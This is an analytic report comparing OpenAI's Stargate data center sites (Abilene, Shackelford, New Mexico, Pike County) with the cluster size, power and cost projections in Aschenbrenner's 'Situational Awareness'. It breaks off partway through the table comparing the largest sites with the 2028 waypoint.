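# OpenAI's Stargate project compared with Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster projection

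## What Aschenbrenner projected and what Stargate announced

Stargate is OpenAI's program for building the data centers that train and run its AI models. It began in January 2025, when OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced that they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. Seven months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had forecast that such data centers would grow about tenfold every two years, until around 2030 a single one would cost a trillion dollars and use a fifth of the electricity the United States produces. The forecast gives dates, sizes and prices, and the 2026 date has now arrived.

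In his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the cognitive work people do, is plausible by 2027. He also argues that the race to build it will require an industrial mobilization, which the United States should host. He turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, which nearly failed in July 2026, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

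### The projected clusters

The *Situational Awareness* chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects the size of the world's largest training cluster at a series of dates. A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can train one model together. Aschenbrenner measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard when he wrote. He counts growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Each dated row of his table can be compared with a real project.

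| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | +1 OOM | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | +2 OOMs | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| ~2028 | +3 OOMs | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
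| ~2030 | +4 OOMs | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The starting point is the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts estimate that the cluster had about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. One H100 has the computing power of two or three A100s, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s.

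From there Aschenbrenner extends a trend. The computing used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and he lets the largest cluster grow at the same pace. With t as the number of years since August 2022, its size is

N(t) = 10,000 × 10^(0.5 × t) H100-equivalents.

That step assumes that training runs stay the same length. If a lab trains a model for longer, the cluster need not grow as fast as the computing used in training.

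Aschenbrenner allows 1 kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent. The H100 chip alone draws 700 watts, and SemiAnalysis estimates about 1,400 watts including cooling, networking and storage. His figure therefore implies some efficiency gain over the H100, but no further gain from one waypoint in his projection to the next.

The cost column starts at about $500 million for the GPT-4 cluster, which Aschenbrenner estimates in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at a dollar an hour each for two to three years costs about that much. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and chips make up around half the price of a cluster, so the total is again about $500 million. He doesn't use the familiar figure of $100 million for GPT-4 because it covers only a few months' rent, and a company that wants one of the largest clusters in the world has to build it. Later clusters cost less per unit of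 computing because he assumes that the number of operations a dollar buys (FLOP per dollar) improves by roughly 35% a year.

In the 2026 row, four years of growth at half an order of magnitude a year make the cluster 100 times the size of GPT-4's, or 1 million H100-equivalents. At 1 kilowatt each, they need 1 gigawatt. The cluster would cost 100 times $500 million, or $50 billion, at 2022 prices, and about $15 billion after four years of 35% annual improvement. Aschenbrenner's "$10s of billions" covers both amounts. It also covers the current typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the size and cost of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements.

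The formula is continuous, so its value changes within the year, reaching 1 million in August 2026 and about 1.5 million in December. But Aschenbrenner marked almost every number in the table as approximate with a tilde, so a gap of a few months in either direction is not evidence against his projection.

Aschenbrenner's cost figures for the later years do not quite follow from his assumption that compute per dollar improves by 35% a year. A cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices. Eight years of 35% gains would divide that by 11, giving about $450 billion, but his table lists a trillion for 2030. The same calculation for 2028 gives about $83 billion, short of the table's "hundreds of billions". Gains of about 22% a year would produce the trillion-dollar figure, and starting the 35% gains only in 2024 would come close to it. Aschenbrenner also expected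 the need to build new power plants to push costs up, which would narrow the gap. Still, the table's chip and power figures are a firmer basis for comparison with Stargate.

Aschenbrenner calls his numbers "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations", and he would count it as within the error bars if the trillion-dollar cluster delivered 4.5 orders of magnitude instead of 4. If chips needed less power than expected, he would expect companies to use the same amount of power and get more computing out of it. In a footnote, he expresses a larger doubt about how far developers could spread one training run across locations. Finding 10 or 100 gigawatts would be much easier if they could use 100 locations. His case for AGI does not depend on the trillion-dollar cluster, because he thought it "pretty likely" that one costing about $100 billion or less would be enough. The larger cluster would be for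 superintelligence, or for AGI if that proved harder than he expected.

### The announcement of January 21, 2025

In Aschenbrenner's view, power, land, permits and construction had replaced willingness to spend as the main obstacles to larger clusters by mid-2024. The Stargate announcement is nevertheless almost entirely about money. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank presented a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, but the announcement omits the amounts they contributed. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. The technology partners were the chip designer Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia,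 Oracle and OpenAI itself. Construction had already begun in Abilene, Texas.

That text gives no power figure, and neither do the speeches at the White House the same day, transcribed in Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). Son called the $500 billion a goal to reach within the president's term. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction in Texas, with ten more to follow. President Trump promised emergency declarations that would let the companies build power plants at the data centers.

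OpenAI began to describe the project's power capacity over the following weeks. On January 30 it issued a *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects*, seeking land and power for a "multi-gigawatt" fleet. It gave no total, but asked bidders how much power they could offer in early 2027 and early 2028. In February, according to the trade publication DCD, the company's executives spoke of five to ten campuses, each able to support a gigawatt or more. That implies a minimum of 5 to 10 gigawatts for the whole program, depending on the number of campuses.

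The 10-gigawatt target was in print by July 22, 2025. In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), OpenAI described its January commitment as one "to invest $500 billion into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure" over four years. In September, *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center sites* (OpenAI, 2025) also dated the figure to January. The partners may well have had 10 gigawatts in mind from the start, since the talk of campuses in February fits that figure. But the launch announcement, the launch speeches and the request for proposals don't mention it, so treating it as a public promise of January 2025 means relying on OpenAI's later account.

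The meaning of "Stargate" also changed. In January 2025, it was a company with four funders. By July, OpenAI was using the name for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included work with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave, as well as services from Microsoft. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) calls it a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. Capacity counted toward Stargate today may therefore have no connection to the original company, which Son was to chair.

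### An older plan with the same name

Aschenbrenner knew of an earlier version of Stargate, so the project is not a fully independent test of his projection. He cited media reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were working on a $100 billion cluster for 2028 as evidence that clusters on his scale were already on the way. Those reports date to March 2024, when Gardizy and Efrati's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* (The Information, 2024) described a US supercomputer with millions of specialized chips, which executives at the two companies were already calling Stargate. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) reported the name, price and 2028 launch date to a wider audience, a little over two months before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared.

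The 2024 plan was more modest than the projections in Aschenbrenner's table. DCD described it as the fifth phase of the two companies' partnership, with a site that would launch in 2028, grow for another two years, and possibly need up to 5 gigawatts when complete. Aschenbrenner's formula reaches 5 gigawatts at the beginning of 2028, about two years before the plan he cited in support would have reached full size. The plan's price was near the bottom of his range for 2028. The previous phase, a supercomputer in Wisconsin due to start in 2026, could have grown to $10 billion, the low end of his range for that year.

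Aschenbrenner based his waypoints on the growth trend and would have written the same table without the Microsoft plan. But he had good reason to think that OpenAI wanted a project of this size this decade, so Stargate's existence alone is weak evidence for his projection. A better test is whether the sites arrive at the size and on the date he gave, which the 2024 reports could not settle. Microsoft would probably have financed the 2024 version of the project, but it was only a technology partner in the one announced in January 2025. OpenAI still wanted large sites, and DCD notes that between the two announcements it gave the White House a plan for data centers of 5 gigawatts each.

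### Comparing like with like

Stargate's 10 gigawatts is a total for many sites, while the 10 gigawatts in Aschenbrenner's 2028 row is for one training cluster. The two figures are comparable only if OpenAI can train a single model across several campuses. That is plausible, because Aschenbrenner has a footnote on spreading training over many places, and Axios' *Stargate alliance makes short list of states for data center buildout* (2025) reported a plan to connect all the campuses. But a connection between sites does not show that one training run spans them. Stargate's $500 billion is four years of spending on a whole program, so its proper counterpart is Aschenbrenner's separate table of yearly world AI investment, not the price of one cluster.

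A data center's power can be measured as IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, or as facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI sets facility power at 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else, unless a site's own records indicate another ratio. At 1.4, a site with 1 gigawatt of facility power has about 710 megawatts for its computers. Aschenbrenner's figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent includes cooling, so his power column is comparable to facility power.

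Computing capacity needs to be checked separately from power, because newer chips do more work per watt and a 1-gigawatt site can hold well over a million H100-equivalents. To calculate H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15 per second. It uses 8-bit operations because it believes most leading training runs use that number format. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a shortfall of 10 or 20% against a waypoint means little.

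Aschenbrenner's waypoints describe clusters that can train a model in the year given, while OpenAI's figures often describe an earlier stage. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, the company wrote that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029. According to Bloomberg, this meant signing contracts. A contract can precede a working building by years, so capacity on order has to be counted separately from capacity under construction and capacity in operation.

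OpenAI may not use all of a finished site for training, since it also needs chips to answer users' requests. Aschenbrenner expected this use to eventually take a strong majority of all AI chips, and he cited Meta, which at the time had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. By July 2025, OpenAI was both training models and answering requests at Abilene. A site's total capacity is therefore an upper limit on the training cluster inside it, and the part used to train one model may be considerably smaller.

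## Abilene, Texas, and the one-gigawatt cluster projected for 2026

The campus in Abilene, West Texas, was the first Stargate site to start operating. Its facility power when complete, about 1.2 gigawatts, is close to the one gigawatt Aschenbrenner projected for the largest training cluster of 2026. The campus had probably reached full size by the end of November 2026, about three months later than his formula predicted. But other companies reached a gigawatt sooner, and the largest training run OpenAI has disclosed needed only about a quarter as many chips as the finished campus holds.

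### Who builds, owns and uses the campus

The buildings stand on a 1,100-acre site, part of the Clean Campus of Lancium, which develops power and land for large computing facilities. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* lists "Stargate Site 1" as another name for the campus. Developers first planned a cryptocurrency mine there and changed the design after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026). Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, builds the data centers. Oracle leases them, owns the chips inside and runs them as a cloud service for OpenAI. Much of the money for the buildings comes from a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe and the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Sacra.

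Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to May 31, 2024, just before Aschenbrenner published his essay and almost eight months before the White House announcement, so the Stargate company did not start the project. The early start also explains how a site could be anywhere near the one gigawatt projected for 2026. Although work initially moved at record speed, Abilene took almost two and a half years to go from bare land to eight buildings.

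Most of the electricity comes from the Texas grid. Crusoe also installed gas turbines at the data center to supply it directly. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, the turbines have a combined capacity of 360 megawatts, took 13 months to install, and were ready in January 2026. Oracle calls the plant a backup. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, thinks the turbines may have powered training until the full grid connection was ready, since a training run can tolerate interruptions better than a service with users waiting.

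### From 103 to 824 megawatts

Epoch AI lists each of the eight buildings at about 103 megawatts of IT power and roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image, Crusoe announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Regulatory filing, satellite images |
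| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Satellite images, an Oracle post in April |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation from earlier buildings |

The September 2026 row is the best supported. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer. He gave no date for the other two.

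Epoch AI estimated when Building 8 would start operating by comparing it with Building 3. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI's note allows seven months from that stage to operation, which puts Building 8's start in early November. But Epoch AI's timeline now puts Building 3's start in late May, eight months after the September image, and the same reasoning would put Building 8's start in late November.

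Oracle's delivery figures suggest a similar date. Magouyrk said Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. At that pace, delivering the roughly 100,000 chips for the last two buildings would take a little over two months, until about mid-November. So the campus was probably complete by December 2026, but none of Oracle, Crusoe or OpenAI appears to have announced its completion.

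An earlier estimate of Abilene's capacity from satellite images was too high. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts of facility power, because four buildings looked finished from above. Five days later Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 gigawatts the next day. A finished shell with its chillers in place can evidently sit for a month or two before the computers inside are working, and satellite images show that last stage poorly.

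### Delays and outages

Crusoe began putting up the two buildings of the first phase in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were running. That is the shortest time recorded in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, although Epoch AI thinks the second building wasn't ready until December. The next two went more slowly. Crusoe started on them in March 2025 and planned to finish in March 2026, but Cleanview found them still offline in June, a little after the date of May 23 that Epoch AI had estimated. Oracle's numbers suggest that both are nearly right, since they imply about 170,000 chips on site by the end of May, enough for three buildings and part of a fourth.

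The completion date for the whole campus also slipped. In early March 2026, completion was still scheduled for mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle publicly insisted that the site "remains on schedule". By March 27, Crusoe (2026) expected to finish by the end of the year.

During its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, Cleanview writes, citing The Information. One of these outages, which came after severe winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling, strained relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

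### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025 the partners announced a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the campus, but they dropped it in March 2026. Three weeks later Microsoft took over the neighboring project, which Crusoe describes as a 900-megawatt site with two buildings and its own power plant. Together with OpenAI's eight buildings, it would bring Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. The dropped expansion and Microsoft's project may be largely the same construction, because Microsoft's two buildings have 336 megawatts of IT power each, or 672 in total. Abilene should therefore get the ten buildings Ellison mentioned in January 2025, but two of them are for Microsoft, and Crusoe expects to power up the first of those two only in mid-2027.

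Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding further "but ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations." Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to drawn-out financing talks and OpenAI's changing needs. The Information's reporting, as summarized by Tom's Hardware, gives a more specific reason. Power for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, so OpenAI would have been committed to a site designed for the previous generation of chips.

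Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its rebuttal addressed the existing campus and its wider agreement with OpenAI and did not mention the expansion lease. According to The Information, OpenAI had declined the extra space several weeks before the news became public, and Oracle had planned to go ahead for a different customer but then withdrew too. Meta then considered leasing the site, with Nvidia's help, before Microsoft took it.

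Weak demand for computing is an unlikely explanation, since other companies came forward quickly. If The Information is right, the episode fits Aschenbrenner's view that power had become the main constraint on large clusters. It also limits OpenAI's capacity in Abilene to 1.2 gigawatts, so any larger OpenAI cluster must be elsewhere or span several sites. Oracle's next gigawatt-scale campus for OpenAI is in neighboring Shackelford County.

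### Abilene against the 2026 waypoint

The September column below shows what Oracle says it has delivered, and the November column adds the two buildings that Epoch AI estimates are running.

| | Aschenbrenner, ~2026 | Abilene, September 2026 | Abilene, November 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | ~1 million | 764,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Facility power | ~1 GW | ~0.9 GW | ~1.2 GW |
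| Capital cost | tens of billions | $23.4 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Facility power per H100-equivalent | 1,000 W | ~1,180 W | ~1,180 W |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | ~$15,000 | ~$30,600 | ~$30,600 |

The full campus's computing capacity is within 2% of Aschenbrenner's waypoint of one million H100-equivalents. His growth formula reaches that size in August 2026 and about 1.3 million by the start of November, so Abilene was roughly three months late. If the last two buildings were not yet running, the campus would be about a quarter short of a million, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. Either result fits his numbers well, given that he presented them as approximate.

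The uncertainty in the estimates is larger than these gaps. Epoch AI usually puts the uncertainty in IT power at a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. For computing capacity, it uses a factor of 1.5 at sites that have not held the size record, which gives roughly 680,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty for Abilene is probably smaller, since Oracle has confirmed the power of six buildings and Crusoe has disclosed the number of chips in each.

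Abilene's power per H100-equivalent is about 18% above Aschenbrenner's assumption of 1 kilowatt. Most of the excess is overhead. The computers alone need about 810 watts, and with the 1.2 ratio of total power to computer power that Epoch AI applies to the largest cloud companies, the total would be 970 watts. Abilene's cooling system recirculates its water instead of evaporating it, which saves water but uses more electricity, especially in a Texas summer.

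The larger error is in price. Aschenbrenner's assumptions give about $15,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, and Abilene works out to twice that. Measured from his 2022 starting price of $50,000, compute per dollar improved by about 13% a year instead of 35%. His estimate of "$10s of billions" was wide enough to cover the error in 2026, but the same error would compound in later rows of his table.

Epoch AI's $31.2 billion is an estimate rather than a record of spending. Epoch AI seems to apply a standard rate, because its figures for Abilene and for Amazon's campus in Indiana both come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. Crusoe's known costs are at least compatible with the estimate. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion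 to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. If he meant IT power, Abilene's buildings and gas plants would cost nearly $16 billion, close to the size of the joint venture. That would leave about half of Epoch AI's total for chips and networking, and Aschenbrenner also put chips at around half the cost of a cluster.

### Rivals and the single-site record

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Abilene third in the world by IT power as of early November, with 824 megawatts. New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, was first with 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, was second with 946. The error range is wide enough that any of these positions could be reversed.

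The sites rank differently by computing capacity. New Carlisle has only 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), because its chips do less 8-bit work per watt. Abilene has more computing capacity than New Carlisle with a fifth less power. Colossus 2 is slightly ahead of both, at a projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio to reach about a million in October.

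Amazon's New Carlisle site met the 2026 waypoint on time, passing 1 gigawatt of power in March 2026, according to Cleanview's satellite analysis. OpenAI's Abilene site had two buildings running at that point and had not reached a gigawatt. Amazon had started at around the same time as Crusoe and relied on the grid. Cleanview concludes that building its own power plants has so far not brought OpenAI a gigawatt any sooner. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence for that, particularly because Abilene also draws mainly on the grid.

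Aschenbrenner's projection concerned the largest cluster in the world, whoever owned it, so the record across all companies is a better test of his growth rate than any one campus. Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten successive records since August 2024, several of them set by the same sites as they grew, and found that the record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. In orders of magnitude,

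log₁₀(3.3) ≈ 0.52 OOM a year,

against Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The level agrees as well: the fitted line starts at 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, where his formula gives 100,000. Abilene has no part in this result, as it never held the record.

Ten data points over less than two years give only a rough growth rate. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, 90% of the fits gave annual growth between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold, or 0.36 to 0.71 OOM. Epoch AI also expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Meta's Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would bring the size of the largest site back to the trend. At the end of October 2026, it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids by almost 40%, to 2.25 million H100-equivalents.

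### Can the campus train one model?

A campus of a million H100-equivalents meets Aschenbrenner's waypoint only if OpenAI can put most of the chips to work on a single model.

The best evidence that OpenAI can train a model across buildings is GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The training run was the company's largest yet and used more than 100,000 chips at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Magouyrk confirmed that the site was Abilene. Each building holds about 50,000 chips, so the run must have spanned at least two. Whether the network would support one run across all eight is not public. OpenAI also uses the campus to answer users' requests.

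Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the Astra run used the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H100s or somewhat more. That is about 25 times the GPT-4 cluster, while Aschenbrenner projected 100 times for 2026. His formula passes 250,000 in about June 2025, so Astra was a little over a year behind the projection when it was released, and somewhat less far behind when it was trained.

The delays at Abilene may account for much of this. The campus had only about 100,000 working chips until late May 2026, so if OpenAI did most of the training before then, Astra used nearly all of them. A larger run may follow. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 chips online. Eight Abilene buildings hold about that number, though Huang may have had other sites in mind.

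The same gap between sites and training runs was visible a year earlier. In June 2025, an independent check of the essay's numbers against public data found that world investment, chip production and electricity use were roughly on course, but the largest single training jobs were not. Those jobs used 100,000 to 150,000 H100-class chips, compared with a projected 300,000 or so. The check attributed the shortfall to networking, cooling and power delivery, since the chips were available. It may have understated the shortfall, because it counted Meta's Llama 4 among the 100,000-chip runs and a reader objected that Meta had used only 32,000. Yet that same month New Carlisle opened with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the projected size.

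## The multi-gigawatt sites and the ten-gigawatt cluster projected for 2028

Aschenbrenner projected a single cluster with 10 gigawatts of power and 10 million H100-equivalents for 2028. OpenAI has no room to grow beyond 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, so it would need newer sites to approach that scale. If the developers keep to their schedules, Stargate's American sites would together have more than 9 gigawatts and well over 10 million H100-equivalents by about the end of 2028. The largest site would have a quarter of the power and half the computing capacity that Aschenbrenner projected for the single cluster.

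Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey of the American sites and its later pages on three of them.

| Site | Developer | Planned power | Source of power | Expected date | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1.4 GW IT, ~2 GW facility | On-site gas engines | August 2027 to November 2028 | Under construction, full gas permit in November 2026 |
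| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex | 1.75 GW IT, ~2.45 GW facility | On-site fuel cells running on gas | End of 2028 | Under construction, without power in November 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 0.86 GW IT, 1.2 GW facility | Mostly new generation and storage | End of 2028 | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW facility | Grid | End of 2028 | Foundations in February 2026 |
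| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW facility | Grid | End of 2028 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | Under 0.3 GW facility | Probably grid | Unknown | Some land cleared by February 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | ~8 GW IT | Grid at first, then new gas plants | 0.8 GW in 2028, the rest through 2032 | Lease announced in August 2026, permits pending |
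| Abu Dhabi, UAE | G42 | 1 GW, type unspecified | Unspecified | First 0.2 GW in 2026 | Announced in May 2025 |

The first six sites belong to Stargate. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* lists the five announced in September 2025: Shackelford, Doña Ana, Milam, Lordstown and an unnamed place in the Midwest, later revealed as Port Washington. OpenAI added Saline Township afterwards. The Abu Dhabi project is called Stargate UAE. It is unclear whether Pike County is part of Stargate. OpenAI's announcement of the lease does not use the name, but the developer, SB Energy, is a SoftBank subsidiary. The totals below exclude Pike County.

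### Shackelford County, Texas

Vantage's Frontier campus is 20 kilometers from Abilene. Its ten buildings will each have 140 megawatts of IT power, compared with 103 megawatts per building at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates start dates by adding six months for installing and testing equipment to the completion dates in Texas construction filings. On that schedule, the first building would start in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028, when the campus would have 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

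The research firm SemiAnalysis expected an earlier start. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) said in September that OpenAI would begin operations there "imminently". This may have meant the handover of the first building, which Vantage had promised for late 2026. If installation then took six months, operations would begin in mid-2027, close to Epoch AI's date.

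The campus will not rely on the Texas grid. The power company VoltaGrid is building a gas plant beside it, and its first permit covered 210 engines with 709 megawatts, enough for two or three buildings. Vantage went ahead with all ten at once, before the state had approved power for the rest (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). On November 19, 2026, the state approved 620 engines with 2,582 megawatts (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Gas Power Plant*), 29% more than the campus's estimated facility power. An off-grid site needs such a reserve because it has no other source of power when engines fail or need maintenance.

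### Doña Ana County, New Mexico

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, is the largest Stargate site due by 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1.75 gigawatts of IT power and 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. A stormwater permit lists December 2027 as the end date for that part of the construction, and Epoch AI added a year to be cautious.

However, Epoch AI's power figure may be too high. Holbrook and colleagues put the site's IT power at 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's figure equals the planned 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells divided by 1.4, its usual ratio of facility power to IT power. That calculation leaves no generating capacity in reserve. With a reserve as large as Shackelford's, the fuel cells could support about 1.3 gigawatts of computers, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure, and the campus would hold about 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

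The developers first planned to use gas turbines. In November 2025 they applied for permits for two separate power plants, each sized to emit just under 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, the level at which federal rules require a much longer review. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at full capacity, so its developers offered to limit its operation and asked for a cap of 248.9 tons. State regulators doubted that they could enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developers lowered it to 245 tons, but the state received 7,155 public comments and decided to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developers withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle (2026) announced up to 2.45 gigawatts of them. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the new design would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides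 a year, 92% less than the turbines.

Fuel cells still need gas, and getting the pipeline approved has proved harder than getting the permit. The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, twice refused to let the pipeline cross state land, citing low revenue and environmental concerns (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). After the second refusal, in July 2026, SemiAnalysis warned on X that gas problems could delay the project by one or two years. SemiAnalysis expected a full federal review to take 18 to 24 months, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). In the meantime, trucks carrying liquefied gas could support only 100 to 200 megawatts, and each 100 megawatts would require about 55 tankers a day.

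By September SemiAnalysis was less pessimistic. The pipeline company had moved its target date from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027, and a few days later it proposed a route over federal land, as 杨 reports in *甲骨文“星际之门”关键AI数据中心配套天然气管道两度被拒，寻求改道*. Holbrook and colleagues thought that meeting even the new date would require unprecedentedly fast federal approval. They expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 gigawatts in mid-2028. If they are right, the delay is within the extra year Epoch AI allowed, and the campus could still be complete by the end of 2028.

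New Mexico's supreme court halted Project Jupiter's air-permit proceedings in August, but in September it lifted the order and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In October the state's attorney general called the federal review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*), and Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). A month later the developers sought a delay for the first time, joining the state in asking to postpone the public hearing on the air permit. The buildings already standing had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

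### Pike County, Ohio

Pike County is the only American site on the scale of the ten-gigawatt cluster projected for 2028, but it will reach that scale several years late. OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease there for about 8 gigawatts of IT power, nearly ten times Abilene's. SB Energy will build and own the data center at a former uranium enrichment plant, with a partial guarantee from Nvidia. The first 800 megawatts, slightly less than Abilene's capacity, should arrive in 2028, mostly over existing power lines, and construction will continue through 2032.

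The rest requires about 10 gigawatts of new generation, 9.2 of it from gas. Only about 2 gigawatts of that has entered permitting, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The developer wants to start building this first plant in early 2027 and run parts of it from the third quarter of 2028. The plant and a new transmission line of roughly 50 miles still need approval from Ohio's power siting board. In July Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality filing for the campus incomplete. OpenAI makes the project conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

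If SB Energy added capacity evenly from 2028 to 2032, the campus would pass 10 million H100-equivalents around 2030, assuming the chip efficiency Epoch AI projects for New Mexico. More efficient chips would bring the date forward, but Aschenbrenner's table lists 100 million H100-equivalents for the largest cluster by then.

### The largest site against the 2028 waypoint

| | Aschenbrenner, ~2028 | Shackelford, November 2028 | New Mexico, end of 2028 |
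|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | ~10 million | 3.6 million | 5.1 million |
| Facility power | ~10 GW | ~2 GW | ~2.45 GW |
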